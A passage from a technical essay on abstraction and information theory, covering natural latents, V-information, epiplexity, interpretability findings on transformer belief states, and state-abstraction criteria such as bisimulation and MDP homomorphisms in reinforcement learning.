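Real variables seldom meet the conditions exactly, so the approximate form matters more in practice. Let ε₁ be the number of bits by which Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and ε₂ the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either part leaves. Then, for two parts,

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly from coins whose probability of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero, and knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

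A looser version of redundancy requires only that Z can still be recovered when any one part is removed. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give almost the same estimate as the full set. The error bound worsens as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the rolls as two batches of 500. How well the theorem works therefore depends on how someone divides the world into parts.

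Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and the parts are independent given its value. In the binary streams, the two parts are the past and the future. The past determines the causal state, and the past and future are independent given that state. The causal state is therefore a natural latent exactly when the future also determines it, which means zero crypticity. The stream with even blocks of 1s meets this condition. The stream in which a 0 always follows a 1 has no exact natural latent, because only a constant can be determined from both its past and its future. To predict that stream, an observer must remember information that someone who sees only later symbols could not reconstruct.

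The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Finding it may take more computation than either party has.

### What agents with different goals would all keep

The essay *Natural Abstraction* (2023) approaches relevance through goals. An agent sees a situation X, encodes it as a limited message Z to itself, and chooses an action knowing only Z. A utility function assigns each result a number for how much the agent wants it. The question is then which encoders agents would prefer regardless of their utility function.

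By Blackwell's theorem on the comparison of experiments, one encoder is at least as good as another for *every* utility function if and only if the second encoder's message can be produced from the first's, perhaps with added noise. If it can, an agent with the first message can produce the second and act on it, so the agent loses nothing. Otherwise, the second message makes possible some pattern of behaviour that the first does not. The patterns possible with the first message form a convex set, so a flat surface separates them from the new one, and the direction perpendicular to that surface defines a utility function for which the second message is better.

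This ordering is much stricter than counting bits. For the eight objects, an encoder that keeps shape and colour retains 2 bits and one that keeps only position retains 1, but an agent rewarded for naming the position does better with the second. Keeping shape and colour is at least as good as keeping shape alone for every goal. But if two different encoders each sort the objects into four groups, neither is at least as good as the other for every goal. Only a full copy is at least as good as every other encoder for every goal.

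Agents can agree on a representation when the environment limits what they can care about. If every utility function depends only on the action and some system Y, the minimal sufficient representation for Y is best for all agents. They still disagree about which representation is best if it must have fewer groups than the minimal sufficient one.

Agents agree more strongly when they share a world in which different actions lead to the same outcomes. *Natural Abstraction* constructs one with two independent features, the first with four values and the second with five. An agent that knows the first feature can bring about any outcome it wants 99 per cent of the time, and an agent that knows the second can always do so. If only four messages are available, all agents should record the first feature, because they would succeed only 80 per cent of the time if they used the messages for the second.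 With five messages, they should all record the second feature and forget the first. Agents with the same capacity therefore use the same abstraction even if their goals differ, but the abstractions used at the two capacities have no information in common.

In another of the essay's worlds, agents agree on the best four messages but disagree about the fifth, because each wants it for a case that matters to its own goal. The fifth message adds little for any of them. This is closer to what a believer in shared concepts would hope for, since the agents agree on the coarse picture and disagree about refinements. But both worlds are invented, and the essay leaves open which of them real environments resemble. It also treats the environment as a bare set of states, without the separate parts that natural latents depend on.

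### Predictive states inside trained networks

Researchers can check some of this in transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A transformer trained on text learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. If the network's internal organisation reflects prediction, the residual stream should contain what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state of the source.

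*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported this for small networks trained on artificial sequences. One source of these sequences, Mess3, has three hidden states, so an observer's beliefs are three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible pasts form a fractal. A linear map from the residual stream recovered this fractal, which emerged gradually during training.

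Experiments with a single source reveal little about how a network represents a world with many parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) merged the outputs of five parallel sources into one stream with 432 possible tokens, and nothing in the stream marked the sources as separate. Each source has a three-dimensional state, so joint beliefs about all five vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A network that tracked each source separately would need only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions. Separate tracking loses no information as long as the sources are independent given the tokens seen.

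The networks tracked the five sources separately. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the residual stream. By the end it took 11, compared with a prediction of 10 for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking. The networks also represented the five sources in nearly perpendicular directions. Networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for joint tracking, gave similar results. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the finding to sequences from two interacting agents and again found a separable representation of each agent's beliefs.

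Shai and colleagues then changed the data so that a network loses predictive information if it tracks the five sources separately. They replaced some tokens at random, and because an observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the sources become dependent on one another. At every noise level, the networks' representations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With heavy noise they later expanded and recovered the lost information, while with light noise they stayed near ten.

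This is good evidence that small transformers form predictive states. However, the next-token probabilities for these sources already determine the belief about each one, so the experiment cannot distinguish a network that represents the whole future from one that represents only the next step. The early collapse is harder to reconcile with any of the three proposals. The networks dropped detail that mattered for prediction, so what they kept at that stage depended on how transformers learn as well as on the world they were learning about.

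### Is there abstraction without a goal?

The online essay *No Abstraction Without a Goal* argues that every abstraction implies a goal. An abstraction discards information, so somebody or something has to rank what to discard, and the ranking reflects what they want. In the essay's example, a scout tells his general how many bombers are in the enemy's hangar and leaves out the bluejays. If the scout came back with a poem about nature, that would be an abstraction too, and the general could infer that the scout did not share his goals.

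Readers of the essay objected that anyone can make a map that merges inputs in a way that helps nobody. If whatever the map retains counts as its "goal", the claim is true by definition and explains nothing. Other readers pointed out that the number of bombers affects who will control the land, which buildings will survive and who will live there, whereas the bluejays affect very little. Likewise, two photographs of the same object are much more alike in their coarse brightness than in the last digit of each pixel value, although an odd agent could still care only about those digits.

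*The conversation* presents the most careful version of the dispute, in an exchange between Wentworth and a critic about gas pressure. The critic imagines someone who cares only about where one particle is, and asks why pressure should count as a natural abstraction when it gives that person almost no information. Wentworth replies that the motion of the gas is chaotic, so without extraordinarily precise measurements, nobody can predict the particle's later position any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. The critic answers that naturalness then depends on the observer's instruments, and Wentworth agrees. He adds that capable agents often learn what they need only late, as in a game that reveals its winning conditions halfway through, so they have reason to learn many abstractions and build new instruments.

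Millidge judges an abstraction by the questions it has to answer, but he expects some abstractions to serve a great many questions. When many random processes interact, they tend to preserve a few quantities and scramble the rest, so a few parameters describe the outcome. His argument is informal, but it explains why the scout's general and his enemy would both want to know the temperature.

Blackwell's theorem rules out the strongest goal-free view, since no compression suits every conceivable goal. The strongest goal-based view also fails if it means that the world puts no limits on which summaries are worth having. The remaining question is how much abstractions overlap among agents with different goals. The critic in *The conversation* reaches the same question and warns that averaging over all possible goals will not answer it, because for every goal that favours pressure one can construct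 another that does not.

Next-token prediction cannot show whether goals or the environment mostly determine what a network keeps, because it gives every network the same goal. A better experiment would train agents in one environment, with the same sensors and capacity, on a range of rewards chosen beforehand. Capacity has to match because it can change the best abstraction on its own, as the example with four and five messages shows. The experimenter could then measure how much uncertainty about one agent's representation remains given another's. If goals matter most, the agents should share little beyond what their rewards jointly require, and changing the rewards should change what they keep. If the environment matters most, they should share much more than that, especially if they learn their goals late. Altering which features of the environment persist and spread should then change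 what they share, even if the rewards stay the same.

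## Does counting bits capture structure that a learner can use?

Two agents' representations can completely determine each other even when one agent cannot use the other's. Suppose one agent stores an image and the other stores the same image encrypted with a fixed key. Each version determines the other, so their mutual information is as high as it can be, but an agent without the key cannot use the encrypted version. How a representation is arranged strongly affects how well a learner can use it, and mutual information does not measure this.

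### Recoding leaves every bit in place

An invertible recoding of X carries the same number of bits about Y as X does. By the data processing inequality, recoding X cannot raise its mutual information with Y, and neither can undoing the recoding. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) lists this invariance as a fundamental problem for methods that learn representations by maximising mutual information.

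We can recode the eight objects by replacing the shape bit with a bit for membership of the group "red square or blue circle" and keeping the colour and position bits. The new description still has 3 bits and carries 0.531 bits about the label, but a learner now has to discover that the group and colour bits reveal the shape only in combination.

The information bottleneck also fails to distinguish structure a learner can use from structure it can't. Wu and colleagues prove that an invertible recoding of the input leaves the objective unchanged, so the scrambled objects have the same bottleneck curve as the originals and the same threshold at β = 1.56. Recoding the representation makes no difference either. An encrypted minimal sufficient representation is still minimal and sufficient, and the definition does not rank the readable version above it.

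### Counting only what a predictor can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose counting only the information that a chosen set of predictors can use. They call this set a predictive family, V. Each predictor f takes an input x, or no input at all, and returns probabilities for Y. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

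H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of log₂ (1/f[x](y)).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors get no input, and V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

For any forecast that a predictor in the family V gives for some input, V must also contain a predictor that gives that forecast for every input. Access to the input therefore can't make the best predictor worse on average, so V-information is never negative. It can be negative for a single example, though, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. Someone who sees a square and forecasts its label at 0.9 gains 0.85 bits when the label is right and loses 2.32 bits when it is wrong, for an average gain of 0.531 bits.

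If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with errors of a fixed size, V-information measures the variance that a linear regression explains.

Suppose each predictor in V can read only one bit. The original description of the objects then has 0.531 bits of V-information about the label, and the scrambled one has none. A program that combines the first two scrambled bits recovers the shape, which raises the V-information to 0.531 bits. Processing can never raise Shannon information about the label. Xu and colleagues make the same point with text encrypted by RSA, a standard public-key system. Encryption removes no Shannon information about the text's topic, because an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the text, but a language model can predict the topic far better after decryption.

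V-information also explains how training a neural network can produce more informative features, even though its layers cannot add Shannon information about what a picture shows. The features have more V-information for a simple classifier than the pixels do.

V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the product is hard, so the primes contain much more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes. V-information is easier to estimate from samples than mutual information is. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a family of predictors of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. One popular estimator of mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so a batch of 256 examples gives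 an estimate of at most 8 bits, however much information there is.

Someone has to choose the predictor family V, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two representations. If the predictors can check only whether the first two bits differ, the scrambled description has 0.531 usable bits and the original has none. A very rich family may overfit the sample, and a very poor one may miss the relationship. V also limits only the work of making a prediction, not the work of finding the predictor, so the best predictor in V may be one that no feasible training run would find.

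### Splitting one object into pattern and noise

V-information still needs a target. Algorithmic statistics, which grew out of talks that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave in 1974, needs neither a target nor a probability distribution. It starts with a single string x and its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints it. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. One can then describe x in two parts, a program that lists S and the position of x in that list, so

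K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂ |S| + a constant.

The first part holds regularities that x shares with the rest of the set. The second holds whatever distinguishes x from them. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest second part for each limit α on the first:

h_x(α) = the minimum of log₂ |S| over sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

A million-bit string might, for example, have a 0 in every odd position and coin flips everywhere else. The simplest model, "any string of a million bits", leaves a million bits to specify. A slightly longer program adds the rule about odd positions and cuts this to 500,000. That program and the remaining bits are together as short as the shortest program for the string, up to a constant. A longer program could also list some of the coin flips, but each bit this adds to the program removes one from the remaining bits, so the total stays the same. The simplest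 model that reaches this minimum total is the algorithmic counterpart of a minimal sufficient representation, and its complexity is the *sophistication* of the string.

| String of a million bits | Shortest program | Part for regularities | Part for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Short | Short: the string itself | 0 bits |
| Typical coin flips | About 1,000,000 bits | Short: "any string of this length" | About 1,000,000 bits |
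| Zeros in odd positions, coin flips elsewhere | About 500,000 bits | Short: the rule for odd positions | About 500,000 bits |

"Short" means on the order of the logarithm of the length, which is about 20 here, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. The random string has by far the highest Kolmogorov complexity of the three, but all three have low sophistication. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) reach the same result in *Algorithmic statistics* for a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros.

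*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) applies the idea to lossy compression. Someone sending a picture of rain over a slow connection could say only that it shows rain and let the recipient place the drops at random. The new picture would almost certainly share all the simple properties of the original. This method treats the positions of the drops as expendable without reference to any task, though they would matter to someone who cared about a particular drop.

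No program can compute K(x) or the structure function in general. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes that an algorithm can keep producing better upper bounds until it reaches the true function, but there is no general way to know when it has. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them. Gregory Chaitin showed that any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it cannot prove how complex a particular string is. The same limit applies to proofs of sophistication.

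A second problem, which the encrypted image also illustrates, is that the shortest program may take any amount of time to run and may be hopeless to find. A good pseudorandom generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. These bits count as simple because a program made of the generator and a few hundred more bits can produce them, but they look like coin flips to any practical learner without the seed.

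### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, keep the two-part description but restrict the programs. A program P must now assign probabilities to possible data, and draw samples from them, within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂ (1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is usually a whole dataset. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X). The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity thus measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

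A secure pseudorandom generator is a short deterministic program that stretches a k-bit seed to n bits, so its output has only k bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to n and its epiplexity is close to a constant. As intuition suggests, the output looks almost entirely random to these observers and gives them almost nothing to learn.

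They cannot search all possible programs, so they estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Counting the bits in a network's stored weights would give far too large a figure when a big network has learned little. They instead measure how much the network absorbs during training. At each step it predicts new data before training on them, and the estimate adds up how much worse those predictions were than the final network's:

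S ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ (1/Pᵢ(zᵢ)) − log₂ (1/P_final(zᵢ))].

This is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is 2.5 million bits. If it reaches 3 within the first thousand tokens, the area is at most about 5,000 bits, and if it never falls, the area is zero. Data therefore score low if they are either trivial or impossible to learn.

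The method estimates the network's size by subtracting one upper bound from another, so the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved that the area bounds one kind of description length, measured relative to the trained parameters that the learning algorithm tends to produce. A slower method, requential coding, gives an explicit code. A "student" network trains on examples drawn from a "teacher" network, and the number of bits needed to encode each example is roughly the divergence of the teacher's probabilities from the student's. The code can be short because any typical example from the teacher will do, so no bits are needed to specify the randomness of a particular dataset. The first method usually gives figures several times larger, but the two tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

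Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule based on each cell's own state and its two neighbours'. They trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps after a given starting state. The starting state determines the answer, so the Shannon uncertainty is zero for every rule. The networks learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. They improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training, and only this rule produced high epiplexity.

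Rule 54 also shows how much the answer depends on the time limit. Networks with little computation had to learn shortcuts, probably by recognising recurring moving patterns and how they collide. Epiplexity rose with the computing budget until a network that worked through the intermediate steps became the better option. It then fell abruptly, probably because this network had learned the short rule itself. The same data can therefore contain much less structure for a more powerful observer. Finzi and colleagues expect, however, that more computation will reveal more structure in natural data at any realistic budget.

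### Does more learnable structure help elsewhere?

If networks reuse what they learn, data with higher epiplexity should prepare them better for unfamiliar tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final board, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the network had to infer the moves that led to it. The board-first version was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained on it were clearly better at judging which player was ahead and about equally good at solving chess puzzles.

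Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random detail such as exact pixel values. These results fit the observation that training on text transfers more widely than training on images, though text and images differ in many other ways.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the link more directly by training a separate language model on each of five text collections. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on other tasks, though with only five points this is suggestive at best. They then chose training data by predicted gains in epiplexity. Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data averaged 43.3 per cent on ten tasks, compared with 42.8 per cent for ADO, an existing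 selection method, and 42.2 per cent with no selection. At 124 million parameters, the lead over ADO was only 0.1 percentage points.

They also trained a model to write synthetic text. Its output became highly repetitive when they rewarded predictable text, and more like noise when they based the reward only on the learner's loss on the latest batch. Rewarding it for raising epiplexity avoided both problems. With this text, the learner's average score on language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But the score also rose to 76.0 with text from a generator that had received no such training, so most of the improvement did not come from rewarding epiplexity.

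The best evidence so far comes from a separate group. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) compared 26 programs that generate abstract symbol sequences for training small networks before they see any real text. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to lead to better predictions of Wikipedia text later, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The final loss on the synthetic data barely predicted this later performance. But epiplexity was better at separating broad kinds of programs than at ranking close variants. In two of three searches for better programs, the final version worked better than an intermediate version that had higher epiplexity.

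Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, but not which structure is useful for a given task. Two datasets can have equal epiplexity and contain unrelated structure, and Finzi and colleagues warn that a high value does not guarantee success on any particular task. An agent deciding which details to drop still has to relate them to something it needs to predict or do.

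## Which situations can a decision-maker treat as the same?

Grouping objects to predict a label doesn't affect which object comes next, but an agent's groupings influence its actions, which determine the situation it faces next. An agent's grouping can therefore be harmless for the current choice and still cause problems later.

Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms, each a row of three squares. The door is at the left end of one room and the right end of the other, and each room has a lamp that stays either on or off. The agent can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving through the door, which ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The room, the square and the lamp give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states.

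The agent can safely ignore the lamp, but it is less clear whether it can ignore its distance from the door. If it treats the three squares of the left-door room as one state, the result of a step left still depends on which square it is on. A model of the merged state has to assume how often the agent is on each square. If all three are equally likely, a step left gets the agent out one time in three, so the model predicts an average of three steps to get out. The true average is two. Abel points out that a Markov model of merged states may lead to good behaviour even if it cannot reproduce the original problem exactly. This model does, because its best plan is to keep stepping left.

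### Five standards for sameness

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted earlier state-merging proposals into five criteria. Most of these criteria use action values. The value of an action in a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. The *optimal* action value is this reward when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

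The table runs from the strictest criterion to the loosest, and any grouping that meets one criterion also meets those below it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises the results in the last two columns. Planning here means working out a policy from a known model of the groups. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience, updating them after each step using the reward received and the estimated value of the best next action.

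| Merge two states if they have the same… | A difference this criterion can ignore | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each group (bisimulation) | A lamp that affects nothing | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Whether half a point is certain or an even gamble on one point | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal action values | A trap in the next room that a good agent would avoid | Optimal | Optimal |
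| Best action and value of that action | The cost of an action that a good agent would not take | Optimal | Finds the best actions, though its values may never settle |
| Best action | How much the state is worth | Can fail | Can fail |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rungs with a grid in which each state also has a colour and a counter. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, so the counter has no effect on any action's value. Raising the colour carries a larger penalty the higher the colour already is, so an agent that keeps all the optimal action values must track colour. Neither action is ever the best one, so an agent that keeps only the best action and its value can ignore both features and track only its position on the grid. If colour and counter can each take 100 values, this cuts the number of states by a factor of 10,000. Merging states by best action alone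 also drops the vertical position, and planning on the result gives a policy that is no longer optimal.

### Why the right action is not enough

A grouping can fail even when the same action is best in every state of a group. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a small example with two successive choices. Choosing A first gives no reward and leads to a rich state, where either action gives a reward of 3. Choosing B first gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor state, where A gives no reward and B gives 1. The best plan is to start with A, for a total reward of 3.

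B is a best action in both the rich state and the poor one, so an agent that merges states by best action can treat them as one. Both opening moves then seem to lead to the same state. Since B gives a larger immediate reward, the agent learns to start with B and ends up with a total of 2 instead of 3. It needs to distinguish the two states to choose its first move well, even though it doesn't need to for its second. Jong and Stone credit McCallum with the general observation that the distinctions needed to *represent* an optimal policy may be too few to *learn* it. The fourth criterion in the table avoids the problem by keeping the two states separate, because one is worth 3 and the other 1.

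Jong and Stone still wanted to use such groupings, because people can discover them from policies learned on earlier tasks. They confined each grouping to an *option*, a routine that the agent can start or ignore while it continues to track the full state. If the grouping is misleading somewhere, the agent learns not to use the option there. Each option also has a 1 per cent chance of ending at every step, in case the agent gets stuck in a bad one.

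They tested the discovery method on Taxi, a standard problem in which a cab must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The destination should not matter until the passenger is aboard. Statistical tests on 25 runs of Q-learning showed that the destination was irrelevant on every square when the passenger was waiting in one corner. Once the passenger was in the cab, it mattered everywhere except on four squares from which driving north was always a best move.

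### Same consequences for every action

Bisimulation avoids these traps by preserving everything that could affect rewards, now or later. Two states s and u may share a group only if, for every action a and every group C,

r(s,a) = r(u,a) and P(C|s,a) = P(C|u,a),

where r is the reward and P(C|s,a) is the chance of landing in group C. The idea came from the study of concurrent computer programs, where it expresses the notion that two systems can imitate each other step by step.

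The definition refers to the groups it defines, but a simple procedure finds the coarsest grouping that satisfies it. The procedure starts with all states in one group and splits a group whenever its states differ in reward or in their chances of reaching a current group. In the two rooms, the first pass separates the squares next to the doors from the rest, since only they can earn a reward, and from each other, because a step left earns it in one room and a step right in the other. The second pass separates the middle squares, which lead to the door squares, and the third separates the two far squares from each other. No pass separates the lit and unlit versions of a square, so the 12 states end up in six groups, one for each square.

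The result resembles the causal states described earlier, but bisimulation keeps only the distinctions that affect rewards. An agent can ignore a ticking clock, however predictable, if it never affects a reward.

Exact equality is too strict a test for most real problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact criteria allow no abstraction when no two situations are exactly alike. Suppose the doors give a reward of 1 when the lamp is off and 0.98 when it is on. Every lit state now differs from its unlit counterpart, so there are 12 groups again. An agent that estimates rewards from experience will find small differences like this even where the true rewards are equal.

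A distance between states solves this problem. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, describe bisimulation metrics as a stable, quantitative counterpart of bisimulation. In one common form, the distance satisfies

ρ(s,u) = max over a of { |r(s,a) − r(u,a)| + γ W(P(·|s,a), P(·|u,a)) }.

The Wasserstein distance W compares two sets of chances. If each is a pile of earth spread over the states, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance ρ it travels between states. Since W depends on ρ, ρ appears on both sides of the formula. To find it, one starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge, which they do because γ is below 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers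 the case without discounting.

The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it is never smaller than the difference between their optimal values. The distance between the lit and unlit versions of a square is 0.02 for the square next to the door, 0.018 for the middle square and 0.0162 for the far one. It shrinks because the difference in reward comes later. A designer who accepts errors of that size can again merge the lit and unlit versions of each square.

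However, small errors can add up over a long task. Abel shows that if an agent merges states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε, it loses at most 2εR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent could lose up to 2 out of a maximum value of 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because no policy could earn more than 100. Another problem is that state s may be close enough to u to merge, and u to v, while s and v are too far apart. One remedy is to divide action values into bands of fixed width and merge states whose values fall in the same bands.

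### Left in one room, right in the other

Bisimulation still treats the two rooms as entirely different, although a person would say that the task in both is to walk towards the door. The door is to the left in the first room and to the right in the second, and bisimulation compares left with left. From the square next to the door, a step left earns a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. The step also ends the task in the first room but leaves the agent two steps from the door in the second, which adds 0.81 after discounting. The bisimulation distance between the two squares is therefore 1.81, although both have an optimal value of 1.

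A *homomorphism* merges states and relabels their actions. It maps each state s to an abstract state f(s) and each action a to an abstract action g(s,a), which may depend on the state. The abstract pair must give the same reward as the original pair and the same chances of reaching each abstract state. In the two rooms, g maps "left" to "towards" in one room and "right" to "towards" in the other. The 12 states now fall into three groups, one for each distance from a door.

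Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, also turn this into a distance. They match each action in one state with the action in the other state whose consequences are most similar, and do the same in the opposite direction. The distance between the states is the largest difference between any matched pair. It is never larger than the ordinary bisimulation distance, and it is zero exactly when some homomorphism merges the states. The two squares next to the doors are 1.81 apart by the ordinary measure and zero apart by this one.

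Taylor and colleagues tested both distances on a cross-shaped grid with a reward at the centre and four arms of six squares each. Going south in the northern arm is equivalent to going north in the southern one, yet no two squares are bisimilar. As they allowed larger errors, the matched distance quickly reduced the 25 squares to six or seven groups, close to the natural seven, with one for the centre and one for each of the six distances from it. The ordinary distance first merged neighbouring squares in the same arm, which can behave quite differently. To keep the comparison fair, Taylor and colleagues allowed the matched distance only half as much error, because its guarantee is twice as loose.

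A homomorphism simplifies planning more than it simplifies perception. An agent that has decided to go "towards the door" must still know which room it is in before it can move. If all states are equally likely, the three groups carry log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for the six bisimulation groups. The one-bit difference identifies the room, and the agent still needs it to translate the abstract action into a movement, so counting only the bits in the abstract state overstates the saving.

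### Letting an expert define the loss

The distances above come from rewards, which a designer doesn't always know. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, use an expert's behaviour instead. In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert who is pursuing an unknown reward. Abel and colleagues ask how few groups of states the agent needs in order to do about as well, and they minimise

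(number of groups) + β × (average value lost compared with the expert).

No efficient method is known for solving this directly. They therefore replace it with a deterministic information bottleneck, in which the expert's action plays the part of the target Y:

H(Z) + β × (average of D(expert's action probabilities in s ‖ action probabilities for the group of s)).

Here Z is the group, and the average is over the states that the expert tends to visit. They prove that a function of the second objective is an upper bound on the first. In the proof, low entropy limits the number of groups in regular use, and an average divergence of k limits the lost value to √(2k) times the largest possible value.

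Both limits are loose. With four equally common groups, and ignoring any group that occurs less than 1 per cent of the time, the first limit allows about 30 groups. The second provides no guarantee once k reaches 0.5.

Their algorithm, DIBS, is the deterministic bottleneck algorithm described earlier, but it uses the expert's action probabilities instead of label forecasts. It starts from random groups, then alternates between moving each state to its best group and updating the groups.

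Suppose the expert in the two rooms steps towards the door 95 per cent of the time and spends equal time in each room. A single group has a divergence of 0.714 bits, while one group per room has an entropy of 1 bit and no divergence. A single group is therefore best when β is below 1/0.714 = 1.40, and one group per room is best above that. The best grouping never separates situations by distance from the door, because the expert behaves the same way at every distance.

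That example also shows a weakness of DIBS, which can merge states that differ greatly in value because its divergence compares only the expert's actions. If an expert chose B in both the rich and the poor state of Jong and Stone's example, DIBS could merge them, and an agent that learned from rewards on the merged states could make the same mistake as before. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that merging by optimal action can make learning harder, and they leave open which kinds of compression help an agent learn. Their guarantee applies to a policy that imitates the expert.

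The first experiment used Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid with a reward in the far corner. The expert acted optimally except for a 5 per cent chance of moving at random. Over 500 runs at various settings of β, policies with a single group lost about 0.45 in value compared with the expert, while policies with two groups were nearly as good as the expert's. DIBS roughly matched the expert from β = 1 upwards. In example runs, it used four groups at β = 1, five at β = 2 and nine at β = 20, but the extra groups brought no further improvement. A version with random encoders hardly improved until β reached 1, and Abel and colleagues suspect this is because its search is harder.

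They also applied the random version to the video game Breakout, where a neural network compressed four consecutive screens into 25 noisy numbers and predicted the expert's action from them. Higher β gave better play and kept more of the picture. At β = 2,048, another network could reconstruct the paddle's position and the shape of the wall of bricks much better than at β = 2. Even the best agents played worse than the expert, possibly because 25 numbers were too few.

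### Refining the groups as learning proceeds

So far the designer has chosen one level of detail and kept it. A coarse grouping makes early learning easier but limits how well the agent can eventually perform. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proposes a rule for when to switch to a finer grouping.

The method uses *soft state-action abstractions*, which are homomorphisms with random maps. One encoder assigns each state to abstract states with certain probabilities. Another does the same for actions and can depend on the current state, so "left" can become "towards the door" in one room and "away from the door" in the other. Decoders map the abstract states and actions back to concrete ones. An abstract action's reward and its probabilities of reaching each abstract state are averages over the concrete state-action pairs that the decoders return.

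Rosas then proves that

largest error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. It is the largest change that one more planning update would make to the abstract values. The abstraction error measures how far the simplified problem is from the real one. It is the largest average distance, over all states, between a state and what comes back after encoding and decoding it, with each action matched to its closest counterpart.

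The proof starts from the standard fact that if looking one step ahead changes a value estimate by at most e, the estimate's total error is at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ), because the discrepancy can recur at every later step with a further discount. Rosas splits e into a part that arises within the abstract problem and a part that arises from translating between the two problems. The bound requires the distance between any two state-action pairs to be at least as large as the difference in their one-step values. Suitable bisimulation distances meet this requirement.

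With γ = 0.9 and abstraction and learning errors of 0.05 each, the bound is (0.05 + 0.05)/0.1 = 1.0. If no reward exceeds 1, values can be as high as 10, so the estimate may be off by up to a tenth of that maximum. Each planning update reduces the learning error by at least 10 per cent. After 22 updates, the learning error is below 0.005 and the bound has fallen to about 0.55. Further updates on the same grouping cannot take the bound below 0.5. A finer grouping with an abstraction error of 0.01 would lower that limit to 0.1.

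The rule follows from this: keep learning while the learning error is the larger of the two, and refine the grouping once it falls to the scale of the abstraction error. To produce groupings of every fineness, Rosas minimises

I(S;S′) + λ I(S,A;A′|S′) + β × (average distortion),

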